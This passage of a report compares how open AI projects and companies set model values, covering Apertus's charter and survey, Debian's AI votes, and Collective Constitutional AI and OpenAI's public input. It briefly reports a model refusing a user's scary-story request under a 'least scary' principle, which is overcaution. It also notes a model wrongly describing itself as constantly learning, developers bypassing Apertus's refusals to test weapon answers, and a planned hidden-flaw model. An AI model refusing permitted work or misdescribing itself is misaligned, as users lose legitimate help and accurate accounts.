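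3. Qwen3-32B read the whole charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9. It then compared the five best answers in pairs.
4. The team trained Apertus to favor the answers that ranked higher.

The last step used a method called QRPO, which turns each rating into a rank:

Reward = number of Apertus's ten answers that rated no higher ÷ 10

If an answer scores 7.4, and eight of Apertus's own ten answers scored 7.4 or less, its reward is 0.8. Training makes answers with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely, while a penalty keeps the model from changing too much.

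Sorting the prompts mattered because a ready-made reward model, which did not use the charter, rated the answers to undisputed prompts. Qwen3-32B's sorting matched the judgments of volunteers at the two universities 73 percent of the time. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only 52 percent of the prompts, so there was often no clear right answer. Some political questions were probably sorted as undisputed, which meant their answers were not rated against the charter.

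The team numbered the charter's clauses so that the judge could base its ratings on the text. But they also instructed the judge not to think or explain and to give its rating "with only the number," so there is no record of which clause lowered an answer's rating.

The test of the judge was also limited. The team used Qwen3-32B to make good answers progressively worse, for example by adding false facts or typing errors, and checked whether the judge's ratings fell accordingly. This shows whether the judge can detect bad answers, but not whether its ratings match Swiss residents' understanding of neutrality. Cohere had similarly used GPT-4 to choose the better answers for Aya's safety training.

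Finally, the team put a summary of the charter into the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, and added a few lines of "Swiss Context," including an instruction to emphasize "federalist principles." Anyone who runs Apertus can delete these instructions.

The developers knew that people could also remove the model's refusals. Before release, they bypassed the refusals themselves and asked the model for help making weapons at home. They found its answers no more useful than other easily available sources. They did not try to make the refusals harder to bypass, which they considered out of scope.

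### What residents were asked

The team surveyed Swiss residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and through a research laboratory at ETH Zurich. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report a sample of 163 people and say that about 88 percent of respondents passed an attention check. Probably about 185 people took part, 163 passed, and the table includes everyone, because several of its entries are 0.5 percent and one person in 163 would be 0.6 percent.

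Each person read the full text of all 11 articles, which were presented in random order as hypothetical principles for a chatbot like ChatGPT. For each article, they answered the question "to what extent should AI chatbots follow this principle?" The table below combines the two kinds of "no" answer.

| Article | Always or definitely | Usually or probably | Neutral or unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
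| 1. Response quality | 75.2% | 17.8% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning | 87.1% | 9.7% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 3. Respectful communication | 70.3% | 21.1% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 4. Preventing harm | 91.3% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 5. Resolving value conflicts | 67.6% | 24.9% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| 6. Professional boundaries | 61.8% | 26.3% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| 7. Collective decision-making | 61.0% | 26.5% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
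| 8. Autonomy and privacy | 72.6% | 18.1% | 5.5% | 3.8% |
| 9. Long-term orientation | 59.5% | 26.5% | 9.7% | 4.3% |
| 10. Human agency | 70.2% | 21.1% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| 11. AI identity and limits | 66.1% | 22.4% | 8.2% | 3.3% |

The team reports average agreement of 97.3 percent, excluding neutral answers, and says the results give it confidence that the charter "captures shared Swiss values." The survey is decent evidence that few residents object strongly to the charter, but it doesn't show that the values are especially Swiss. The team surveyed nobody outside Switzerland, and people in most countries would probably agree that a chatbot should use verified facts.

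The format also made agreement likely. Each article combined three to nine clauses, so someone who wanted neutral information but disliked the preference for gradual change could give only one answer to Article 7 as a whole. Respondents were not shown competing principles or disputed questions with two possible replies.

In a second task, respondents ranked the articles by importance. They put knowledge and reasoning first by a wide margin, and also ranked human agency and preventing harm highly. Collective decision-making, which contains the most distinctively Swiss clauses, ranked among the lowest. The ranking was more informative than asking for approval, but it seems to have had no effect on training, since the judge's instructions did not weight the articles.

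Residents were therefore asked to approve and rank a finished list. They did not write principles or choose among alternatives, and the team reports no changes to the charter in response to their answers. They also did not vote on the line about federalist principles, which appears in the system prompt but not in the articles they read.

### Complaints and changes in 2026

Early complaints were mostly about quality. Within weeks of the release, some users called Apertus "unusable" (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its community, replied that the model was never meant to rival ChatGPT and that others should adapt it to their needs. By September 2026, people had downloaded it more than 4 million times, and Lavrovsky knew of over 100 altered versions.

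Some of the weakness may come from the data rules. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Ibrahim that being truly open source excludes some data and affects performance. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models. The rules are unlikely to explain all of that gap, because closing it also takes money and computing power. Lavrovsky acknowledged debate about how much of Switzerland's public computing capacity the project uses.

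Ibrahim (2025) reported in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that Apertus reproduced biases found in large commercial systems, although under the charter it should avoid harmful stereotypes. In SATW's *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, the ethicist Ning Wang argued that developers put performance first and leave inclusion until later, when filters can treat the symptoms but rarely remove the cause.

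Anna Sotnikova, who worked on Apertus's evaluations, has described why bias is hard to correct. EPFL's *The myth of neutrality in Generative AI* reports that when asked whether AI should reflect society as it is or show more diversity, she said "there isn't a single answer." Her answer is reasonable for images of doctors or nurses, but less convincing if a chatbot gives two equally qualified people different career advice.

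The institutions released Apertus 1.5 on July 24, 2026 (CSCS 2026). Jaggi says in EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the new version incorporates feedback on the first. It can process images and audio and reason before answering, and it follows instructions better.

Liip, a Zurich company that tests models on residents' questions about the city, found that Apertus 1.5's answers stuck to their sources only slightly better than the first version's. Version 1.5 scored 0.56, compared with 0.53 for the first version and 0.84 for a recent OpenAI model (Liip, 2026). This weakness matters more than most because survey respondents had ranked verified facts and sound reasoning first. The software that finds the sources may account for some of it.

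Lia Rumantscha, an outside group that represents speakers of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, says its translation system helped improve Apertus (*Apertus übersetzt jetzt besser ins Romanische*, October 2026). In September, the developers also made Apertus available in Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, and so received direct feedback from everyday use for the first time, according to Anchisi (2026) in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*.

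The developers also toned down a claim about their data rules. In June 2026 the website of the Swiss AI Initiative, the program behind Apertus, described the model as "Compliant at Scale" and built to meet the EU AI Act's requirements. By November the heading was "Responsible at Scale," and the text under it mentioned techniques to respect opt-outs and remove personal information, but not the law. The new wording describes the filters more accurately, because they miss names and small websites.

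The charter has changed less. In 2025 the team planned to open it to a "democratized process" with other institutions and communities. The project has since renamed it the Apertus Charter, and Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* says version 1.5 of the model follows it more closely. There is no sign yet that the planned public revision has begun.

EPFL has shown that it can organize a more demanding consultation. In November 2025 its AI Center and the University of Geneva surveyed 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland about AI in general and brought 40 citizens together for four days of discussion. The EPFL AI Center reports that 57 percent of survey respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, while 42 percent trusted the Swiss authorities to do so. That gives the universities some support for drafting a charter themselves, but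 the assembly was separate from Apertus and did not revise its charter. The next major version, Apertus 2.0, is due in 2027.

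## Which ways of deciding worked and which broke down

A project's way of deciding arguably worked if the project reached a decision in time, the people who lost accepted it, somebody carried it out, and it lasted. These tests don't measure whether the decision was good. For example, LAION kept its policy of tagging sexual images in place for 21 months while its dataset linked to pictures of child abuse. A reversal can also be an improvement, as Ai2's new license for Dolma probably was. Acceptance is the hardest test to apply, because people who gave up and left seldom wrote about it.

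The table covers one main dispute from each project and puts Aya and Te Hiku on separate rows.

| Project | Question | Who could speak | Who decided | Objections on record | Later reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | What to put in the Pile | Anyone on its Discord server | The people doing the work | A few, mostly outside the paper | Partly: its host removed Books3 |
| BigScience | What users may do with BLOOM | Registered members | The license's drafters, after discussion | Hardly any from members | No |
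| BigCode | Whose code to use | Approved researchers; code owners could opt out | Two companies and the working groups | Many, in public threads | Partly: the rule on licenses changed twice |
| Open Assistant | How a chatbot should answer | Anyone, on the website or GitHub | Unnamed authors of the guidelines, then volunteers | Hardly any | No, but the project closed |
| LAION | Whether to keep unsafe images | Discord members and outside critics | LAION's team | Yes, in outsiders' papers | Yes, after 21 months |
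| Hugging Face | Whether to host GPT-4chan | Anyone with an account | Company staff | Yes, in public threads | Yes: a warning became a block |
| Ai2 | How to license Dolma | Staff, and users who sent feedback | Staff | None published | Yes, after eight months |
| Aya | What counts as a good example | Registered volunteers | Cohere's staff, then volunteer reviewers | Mentioned without details | No |
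| Te Hiku | Who may use Māori recordings | Unclear | Te Hiku | Other Māori have proposed different terms | No |
| Apertus | Which values a model should follow | Surveyed residents, on a finished text | Project staff | Only as percentages | No |

### How each method did

Letting whoever did the work decide was fast. EleutherAI finished the Pile within six months of its founding, and its choices took effect at once because the people who made them also wrote the software. The project's best-known dissenter complained about losing Literotica but apparently stayed on as an author. The method was weakest at producing lasting decisions. The writers whose books were in Books3 had no part in the decision, and the collection came down when an anti-piracy group objected on behalf of some of them.

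Consensus worked well at BigScience when members could split a dispute into small parts, as they did with the patterns for finding personal data. When time was short, it worked less well, and Hugging Face employees often had to finish the work. It is unclear how much consensus shaped the license, which has outlasted the workshop.

BigCode's steering committee is hard to judge because no known dispute reached it. The project had more trouble keeping its promises, such as regular updates to The Stack. Removing people's code requires somebody to keep doing the work after the decision is made.

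Projects made the most decisions when many reviewers followed written guidelines. Open Assistant's volunteers completed hundreds of thousands of small tasks in a few months, and other teams still use the results. But reviewers could only correct one another in languages that had enough of them, and Aya had too few for Zulu and Sindhi. Merging reviewers' rankings settled which of two answers was better, but rarely whether the chatbot should refuse.

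Staff could make and change decisions quickly. Hugging Face went from putting a warning on GPT-4chan to blocking it within days, and Ai2 replaced a license that researchers found awkward. Outsiders had to persuade the staff, who did not have to explain why they changed a decision.

Opt-outs worked best when they required the least effort from the people they protected, as when Apertus applied website owners' existing blocks to old pages. Questionnaires are harder to assess because neither BigScience nor Apertus reports changing its charter in response to the answers. Forks gave people who disagreed their own version but left the original unchanged.

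Te Hiku's decision has lasted partly because Te Hiku kept the recordings and can still refuse a request.

### Why decisions came undone

Several projects ran out of time because they had to use a computer when it was available. BigScience had built a better tool for finding names in its data but could not test it before training. Deadlines also limited who could take part. Ding and colleagues found that what a newcomer to BigScience could usefully do depended on the stage of the project. By contrast, volunteers could start at any time on The Turing Way, a collaborative online handbook on data science.

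A deadline can help too, because it forces people to decide. BigScience might have argued about personal data for another year if the Jean Zay supercomputer had been available indefinitely.

Organizations that supplied staff or hardware helped projects make some decisions and limited others. Hugging Face's staff kept BigScience on schedule. CoreWeave gave EleutherAI hardware on the understanding that EleutherAI would publish a model, so the group had already made a commitment before its members debated whether to release one.

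Volunteers also left. A developer at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, told Linåker and colleagues that many open AI projects "just appear for one or two months" and then vanish. Masakhane hired a community manager because it had relied on volunteers who left when their jobs or lives changed. At Open Assistant, a few people wrote the guidelines without wide consultation. This worked while the team was active, but after it disbanded nobody had the authority to amend them.

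Some members could not have reached a better decision through discussion alone. LAION's volunteers, for example, could not legally inspect suspected abuse images, so more debate would have helped only if it had led them to seek expert help before publishing.

Projects could not recall copies once they were released, so most of these mistakes were permanent. They therefore had the strongest reason to consult widely before release, but most consulted only their own members at that stage.

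### Money, law and project size

Other differences between the projects, such as money, may explain as much as their ways of deciding. Ai2 still had staff who could revise a license eight months later, whereas Open Assistant ran out of people to maintain its website. But money probably helps only if somebody spends it on maintenance, since BigCode had two companies behind it and still left opt-out requests waiting for years.

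The law explains the two largest reversals, of Books3 and LAION-5B, better than any decision procedure does. A consensus process or a vote might have approved both datasets, but that approval would not have protected either one legally.

The amount of discussion a project needed seems to have depended more on the kind of work than on the number of people. Open Assistant had more than ten times as many participants as BigScience but needed much less discussion, because a volunteer could rank two answers without consulting anybody. BigScience's members made choices that affected one another, such as which languages to include and how to clean the data.

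These nine cases cannot show which method is best, because no project tried two methods on the same question and the questions ranged from pirated books to Swiss neutrality. All nine projects also produced something. Groups that broke up over disputes before releasing anything would have left few papers, so every method probably fails more often than these cases suggest.

The cases also influenced one another. Thomas Wolf helped start both BigScience and BigCode, and BigCode adapted BigScience's license. Apertus trained on Open Assistant's conversations and BigCode's dataset, The Stack. Two projects may therefore have made similar choices because one copied the other, so their agreement is weak evidence that the choice was right. Readers can use these cases to see how a method might fail, but not to estimate how often it does.

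### What developers of 14 projects said

Linåker and colleagues' interviews cover a broader sample, though four of the projects are the same: EleutherAI, BigScience, Ai2 and Aya. The researchers searched Hugging Face for text models whose base versions people had adapted more than 100 times, took the 250 most downloaded, and used the number of discussions as a sign of social activity. They found no community-driven projects this way, so they added some they already knew.

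Most interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. One researcher labeled the themes in each transcript, another reviewed the labels, and the team sent its findings to the interviewees to check. Linåker and colleagues describe five forms of governance:

| Form | Examples | Who mainly decides |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama | Company staff |
| One research institute | Ai2's OLMo | Institute staff, with some influence from partners and donors |
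| Several institutes | OpenGPT-X | The partners, under their agreement |
| Volunteers with a nonprofit sponsor | EleutherAI's Pythia | A core group employed by the nonprofit or close to it |
| Volunteers with a company sponsor | BigScience | Working groups, with the company sometimes having the final say |

The categories are less clear in practice. The researchers describe Aya's sponsor as a nonprofit in their findings and as a company in their discussion. Both descriptions are understandable, because the sponsor, Cohere's research arm, described itself as nonprofit but belonged to a startup. The difference matters to volunteers who want to know who can overrule them.

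The study's findings broadly match the nine cases. In every form, a fairly small group makes the main decisions about training. Linåker and colleagues also found that openness varied less between projects than between stages of the same project. Early work tended to stay within a small team, and many more people joined after release, which helps explain why so many objections came late.

Linåker and colleagues describe BigScience quite differently from its organizers. The organizers describe decisions made by consensus, with a core organizer stepping in when a group asked. According to Linåker and colleagues, Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had final authority, and only the company dealt with the people running the supercomputer. The study also reports that 12 to 45 people worked on the project full-time, whereas the organizers' paper mentions two program managers, one of them full-time.

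Both accounts could be true. The program managers may have been only a small part of the company's contribution, and the chief scientific officer may seldom have used his authority. But members who know one person can decide may compromise sooner.

The EleutherAI developer who criticized BigScience's committees said that guiding dozens of people "is not really about finding agreement" and requires compromise instead. This view is close to the Internet Engineering Task Force's idea of rough consensus, so the complaint may be more about how long BigScience took than about consensus itself.

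The study also conflicts with the cases on post-training. Linåker and colleagues saw little open collaboration there, partly because the work is technical and companies guard their methods. But Open Assistant and Aya brought in thousands of people at this stage. Writing and ranking answers requires little technical skill, so projects could open up this work if they wanted to.

The researchers interviewed developers, not ordinary users or contributors who had left, and they acknowledge that people may have presented their projects favorably. They also focused on successful, well-known projects. One of the four researchers worked for Hugging Face, which sponsored BigScience. The study gives good evidence of how developers think their projects work, but weaker evidence of whether the people who lost an argument thought it was fair.

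### Debian's canceled vote

None of the nine projects held a formal vote in which members chose between competing options on a disputed question. Debian, a free operating system maintained by volunteers, has a constitution that lets its developers do this through a "general resolution." In 2025 they nearly voted on whether an AI model can be free software if nobody publishes its training data.

Debian admits software to the main section of its archive only if it meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines. These require source code, the form in which programmers write and change a program. It isn't obvious whether a model's source code is its weights, which people can modify by fine-tuning, or the data and program that produced them.

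In October 2024, developers discussed whether they needed a vote. Stefano Zacchiroli argued that the team that approves new packages already interprets the guidelines. Another developer (2024), who had agreed with him in an earlier message (2024) that general resolutions are a poor way to build consensus, replied that accepting models without training data went beyond interpretation.

Mo Zhou, who had worked on the question for about six years, circulated a draft in February 2025 and asked for help. Zhou's formal *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025) followed in April. It would have kept a model out of the main section if its training data or training program was unavailable, even if the weights had a free license. It left open whether Debian could distribute such models in its "non-free" section. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) lists eight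 developers who seconded the proposal.

Others wanted different options on the ballot. Thorsten Glaser's *Counter-Proposal* (2025) was stricter and would have required developers to obtain all training material legally and honor its licenses. *Proposal Alternative* (2025), apparently by Sam Hartman, would have accepted some models without their original data. Hartman argued that people who want to change a large model usually train it further instead of starting again, so the model itself can be the best form to modify. His proposal would still have rejected a model if its makers kept a better form for themselves.

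In *Draft*, Mahinovs (2025) proposed treating a complete description of the training data as the source code. The data would be an intermediate product, like a file that a computer generates while building a program. This would spare Debian from storing and distributing enormous datasets, some of which it had no right to share. If a model was too expensive to rebuild, people would still need a practical way to modify it directly.

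The fullest argument for requiring the training data came in a 2025 message to the mailing list, apparently by Russ Allbery. He thought source code should let people inspect how software was made as well as change it. For example, a company could train a model to praise its products, and outsiders would be much more likely to discover this if they had the data. He also thought models that compete with artists should require the artists' consent.

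Hartman has the better argument about modification, since few people could afford to retrain a large model even with all its data, but Allbery is more convincing about inspection. David Thiel found abuse images in LAION-5B by searching the dataset, which he could not have done with only the weights of an image generator.

The practical effects were harder to establish. One developer (2025) asked how many models already in Debian's main section would break the new rule, and nobody had a list. Zacchiroli had looked into GNU Backgammon, an old program that uses trained models to play. He was quoted on Debian's mailing list (2025) as finding that its training data was apparently available but had no declared license.

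Zhou withdrew the proposal in early May. In *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), Zhou explained that people had too little time to write alternatives, which would make the result less convincing. Zhou also wanted to search the archive for affected packages and build a small model with a hidden flaw, to see how anyone would repair it using only its weights. This work would take perhaps two months.

Zhou at first withdrew the proposal on the condition that it would return to the ballot if another option suddenly gained enough support. Hartman (2025), in *Withdrawing my option*, then withdrew his own to avoid an accidental vote, though it lacked enough seconds. Mahinovs (2025) did the same in a reply on the list and hoped that court rulings would settle some of the copyright questions.

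In a reply to Zhou, Allbery (2025) thought this was the right decision and said that people "don't really engage until a GR is actually proposed." Fogel avoids votes because they end discussion, but here the prospect of a vote got more people to take part. The attempt did not produce a decision, but the main proposers agreed to stop. Debian had no computing slot to lose, whereas waiting would have done much more harm to a project that had to train a model on a fixed date.

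### The vote Debian held instead

Debian had not voted on Zhou's question by late July 2026. By then its developers were arguing about whether people could use AI to write contributions. Lucas Nussbaum had circulated a draft in February that would allow it (*General Resolution on AI-Assisted Contributions*, 2026). Glaser (2026) resubmitted his counter-proposal and said that replies defending AI were unwelcome because an earlier discussion of it had gone off track. *Debian decides not to decide on AI-generated contributions* reports that this debate mostly died down without a vote.

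In July another developer proposed banning such contributions, and this time the question went to a vote. Developers ranked eight options and "None of the above" in order of preference. Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026) reports that 425 of the 1,045 eligible people voted, or about 41 percent.

The winning option in Debian's vote, "Responsible Use of Generative AI," neither endorses nor forbids the tools. It makes contributors responsible for what they submit, and encourages but does not require them to say when they used AI. It beat every other option head-to-head, so Debian did not need a rule for breaking cycles like those in Open Assistant's rankings.

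The full results of Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) show why the choice of options matters. Voters preferred "Debian is created by humans," which banned AI output from direct contributions, to "None of the above" by 213 to 192, so it might have passed in a simple yes-or-no vote. But it lost to the winning option by 251 to 139. A survey that offers only one text, as Apertus's did, cannot show whether people would prefer a different one.

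The strictest proposal would have added a ban to Debian's Social Contract, its founding statement of principles, and needed three times as many votes for as against. It got 144 votes for and 257 against, so it would also have failed under a simple majority rule.

It is too early to know whether the losers will accept the result. About 30 percent of voters preferred "None of the above" to the winner. Raphaël Hertzog, a developer since 1998, ranked the winning option below four others because it ignored concerns about how companies build AI, but he still put it above "None of the above." In *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, Hertzog (2026) was glad the ballot was secret and worried about losing friends over his views. Writing two days before voting closed, he expected some people to leave Debian whichever side won. He hoped individual teams could still refuse AI-assisted work, a question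 the winning text does not address.

The ballot also left whoever uploads a package to decide whether its AI-written parts meet Debian's licensing requirement. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that Debian requires clear licensing for everything in its archive but takes no position on the copyright status of AI output.

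## What the cases imply for public input into model values

Debian could hold a vote because it has a constitution and a list of eligible voters, but nobody keeps a list of the people affected by a chatbot. Community projects seem to offer a way around this problem. The argument is that values are more legitimate when they emerge from an open discussion anyone may join than when a company's staff choose them in private. Some organizers have described their projects in similar terms. Cohere's researchers, for example, called Aya "democratic."

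Each step of the argument is weaker than it looks, though the comparison with companies is partly fair because anyone can read Open Assistant's guidelines and search its data for answers they dislike.

### Joining, deciding and consenting

Some projects, such as BigCode, restricted who could join. Even a project with no entry rules attracts volunteers who differ from the general public. Suppose the public is evenly split on whether a chatbot should explain lock-picking, but supporters are three times as likely to volunteer as opponents. Supporters will make up about 75 percent of the volunteers, whether the project attracts 100 people or 100,000. Open Assistant had thousands of volunteers, but most of those who answered its survey were young men. A much smaller sample can represent the public better if the organizers choose it carefully.

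Open discussion also gives people less power than it seems to. Outsiders could read nearly all of EleutherAI's channels, but nobody had to answer their objections.

A decision is legitimate, roughly, if people who disagree with it still have good reason to accept it. Open Assistant's volunteers had such a reason, because they could read the guidelines and chose to take part. That reason doesn't apply to people outside a project, and contributors can't consent for them, however many there are. Writers whose books are in Books3 didn't agree to their inclusion, and a woman doesn't agree when a stranger uses an image tool to make her appear nude in a photograph.

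Asking people for their views is also different from letting them decide, and the difference matters most when the public and the developer disagree. A developer can survey a perfectly representative sample and still do what it had already planned.

Elected governments may be only somewhat better placed to give the public real power over model values. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that "sovereign" models, which countries develop for themselves, have a democratic legitimacy that commercial AI can't claim. This is plausible up to a point, since voters can remove a government that funds a bad model. But few people vote on how a chatbot answers questions, and the staff of Switzerland's Apertus apparently wrote its charter without approval from any public body. In the United States, officials have become very interested in the values of AI models, but *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan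 and Frazier, 2026) points out that regulating what companies put in their statements of values raises problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, asked a cross-section of Americans to write rules for a chatbot. The two organizations used Constitutional AI, the Anthropic method that Apertus later adopted. CIP liked the method because the public could write and check its principles.

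*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 1,002 adults chosen to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not match it by race because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. They also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, since trial runs without this filter had drawn more spam. The filter improved the data, but it excluded people who know little about AI and may still be affected by it, such as job applicants whose letters a model sorts.

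Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree," "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then turned the statements into a constitution:

1. They removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275.
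2. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted.
3. The researchers scored each statement by "group-aware consensus," which multiplies the share of one group that agrees by the share of the other.
4. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." This produced 75 principles.

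The scoring rule makes it hard for a majority to impose a principle on a large minority. Suppose two-thirds of the participants are in group A and one-third in group B. If 95 percent of A and 40 percent of B agree with a statement, about 77 percent of all participants support it. But its score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, far below the cutoff of about 0.72.

The cutoff was imprecise. Each participant saw only some of the statements, so each statement received about 139 votes on average. Even with a random sample, that gives a margin of error of up to 8 percentage points, and more within the smaller group. Some statements near the cutoff probably got in or missed out by chance.

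The researchers made most of the remaining choices. They tried to change participants' wording as little as possible, but small changes could still matter. One principle was to choose the response that is "least scary." The participant who suggested it may have meant that the AI itself shouldn't frighten people, but the trained model refused a user's request for a scary story.

Huang and colleagues do not describe any step in which participants approved the final list. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, although they acknowledge that such trade-offs need much more human input.

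### How the public's model differed

The researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's, to find out what difference the public's principles made. About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behavior rather than bad.

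The public's model showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. The two models did about equally well on general knowledge and math. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model gave evidence that it was real, while the other declined to take a position.

The public's model reflected the political opinions of both liberal and conservative Americans slightly less well than the other model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, so a developer who tried to align a model with the public by copying its opinions would not have built what they asked for.

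Some of the results are less clear. When people compared the models for harm, the scores differed by 22 points, which means one model won about 53 of every 100 comparisons. But the paper labels the measure "harmfulness" in its table and "harmlessness" in its text, so it is unclear which model the raters thought was safer. The public's model also generated a reply to a user that described it as constantly learning and getting smarter. This fit a principle about learning from mistakes, but the other model's reply, that it could not learn from new experiences, was more accurate.

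Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated whether a model trained this way follows a specific principle. The test scores show that the principles people voted for changed the model, but not that the model followed them.

The experiment also gave participants no lasting authority over Anthropic's products. The instructions told them that they would take part in decisions at a leading AI lab, but Anthropic's staff still write the constitution for its chatbot, Claude. In a 2026 talk at Yale Law School, Anthropic employee Joe Carlsmith said he had helped write it (Carlsmith, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*).

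### What OpenAI asked and what it changed

In 2025, OpenAI showed people examples of a chatbot's answers instead of asking them to write rules. It wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt, explained their choices, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer.

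OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with this ranking about 80 percent of the time. The biggest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it seems, because participants agreed with a model's interpretation of the Spec and didn't review the Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation, so the training may partly explain the agreement.

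OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns and tested new wording. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals. Only the researcher noticed that people wanted the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read every response if there are many more participants.

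The proposals then went through internal review. Two outside summaries, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), agree on these outcomes:

| Suggestion | Outcome | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever its subject | Adopted | The old wording was open to interpretation |
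| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | It could enable political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and safeguards |

The change OpenAI adopted mostly clarified what it already allowed. When participants wanted something it didn't yet allow, the company refused or postponed the change. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to its higher-level rules.

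OpenAI's decisions may still have been right. Participants judged each prompt separately, and one persuasive message to one voter looks harmless. The danger comes from sending millions of them, which nobody could see from the examples. But OpenAI did not explain the problem to the participants or ask whether they had changed their minds.

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for adults after all. When many people objected, its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The survey may have had little influence on this decision, because OpenAI had already intended to allow such content eventually.

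### Experiments in 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), that made its participants' reasons easier to examine. It includes about 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers to 986 prompts. Participants wrote some of these criteria and rated others from −10 to 10. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other. The core version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria for each prompt, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the group's dominant views.

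One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version has one criterion for including relevant Islamic context and another for avoiding religious commentary unless the user requests it. The core version, which summarizes the full one, includes neither. Because OpenAI published both, anyone who thinks religion belongs in the answer can see that the core version left it out.

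The researchers tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of the pairs. The criteria therefore describe the group fairly well but are a poor guide to what any one person wants.

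OpenAI still controls the Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganized the Spec around five values, including honesty and care, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company described its role as writing the Spec and setting the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model. OpenAI also says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* it is investing in collective alignment.

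Other researchers have worked on turning people's opinions into principles. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes software that drafts a constitution from people's reasons for preferring an answer and their general statements about values. This software could handle far more comments than the three people who merged statements for Anthropic's experiment, but participants might find it harder to see why their suggestion had disappeared. *Living constitutions* would have people repeatedly draft, test and criticize a constitution. A participant who saw the model refuse to tell a scary story could then fix the principle that caused the refusal.

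CIP has moved toward testing models after companies have built them. It collects views from people in many countries through its Global Dialogues and uses them in Weval, a system for evaluating models. According to CIP's *Democracy and AI*, Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes have used findings from the dialogues. Outsiders can test a model without the company's permission, but they can't force the company to change it.

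In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Landemore writes about how fast AI should advance, but a similar assembly could consider what models should refuse. It could set its own agenda, which participants in the company experiments could not fully do. Companies would still have to agree to follow its decisions, or governments would have to require them to.

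### How the volunteer projects compare

The company experiments asked a broader range of people, while the volunteer projects let people do more of the work.

| Project | Who set the agenda | Who turned opinions into training data | Who could veto | Who could check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Researchers, then participants who added statements | Researchers | Either large opinion group, over a principle; Anthropic, over its products | Anyone, for the votes and principles, but not the trained models |
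| OpenAI's 2025 survey | OpenAI, which chose the prompts | OpenAI's staff and models, which proposed changes to the Spec | OpenAI's reviewers | Anyone, for the participants' responses, but not the internal review |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers, within the organizers' guidelines | Volunteers, who wrote and ranked answers | Reviewers and moderators, over a message | Anyone, for the conversations and several models |
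| BigScience | Working groups | Members, including native speakers who set filters | Members, by raising a major objection; organizers settled a few disputes | Anyone, for the model and part of the data |

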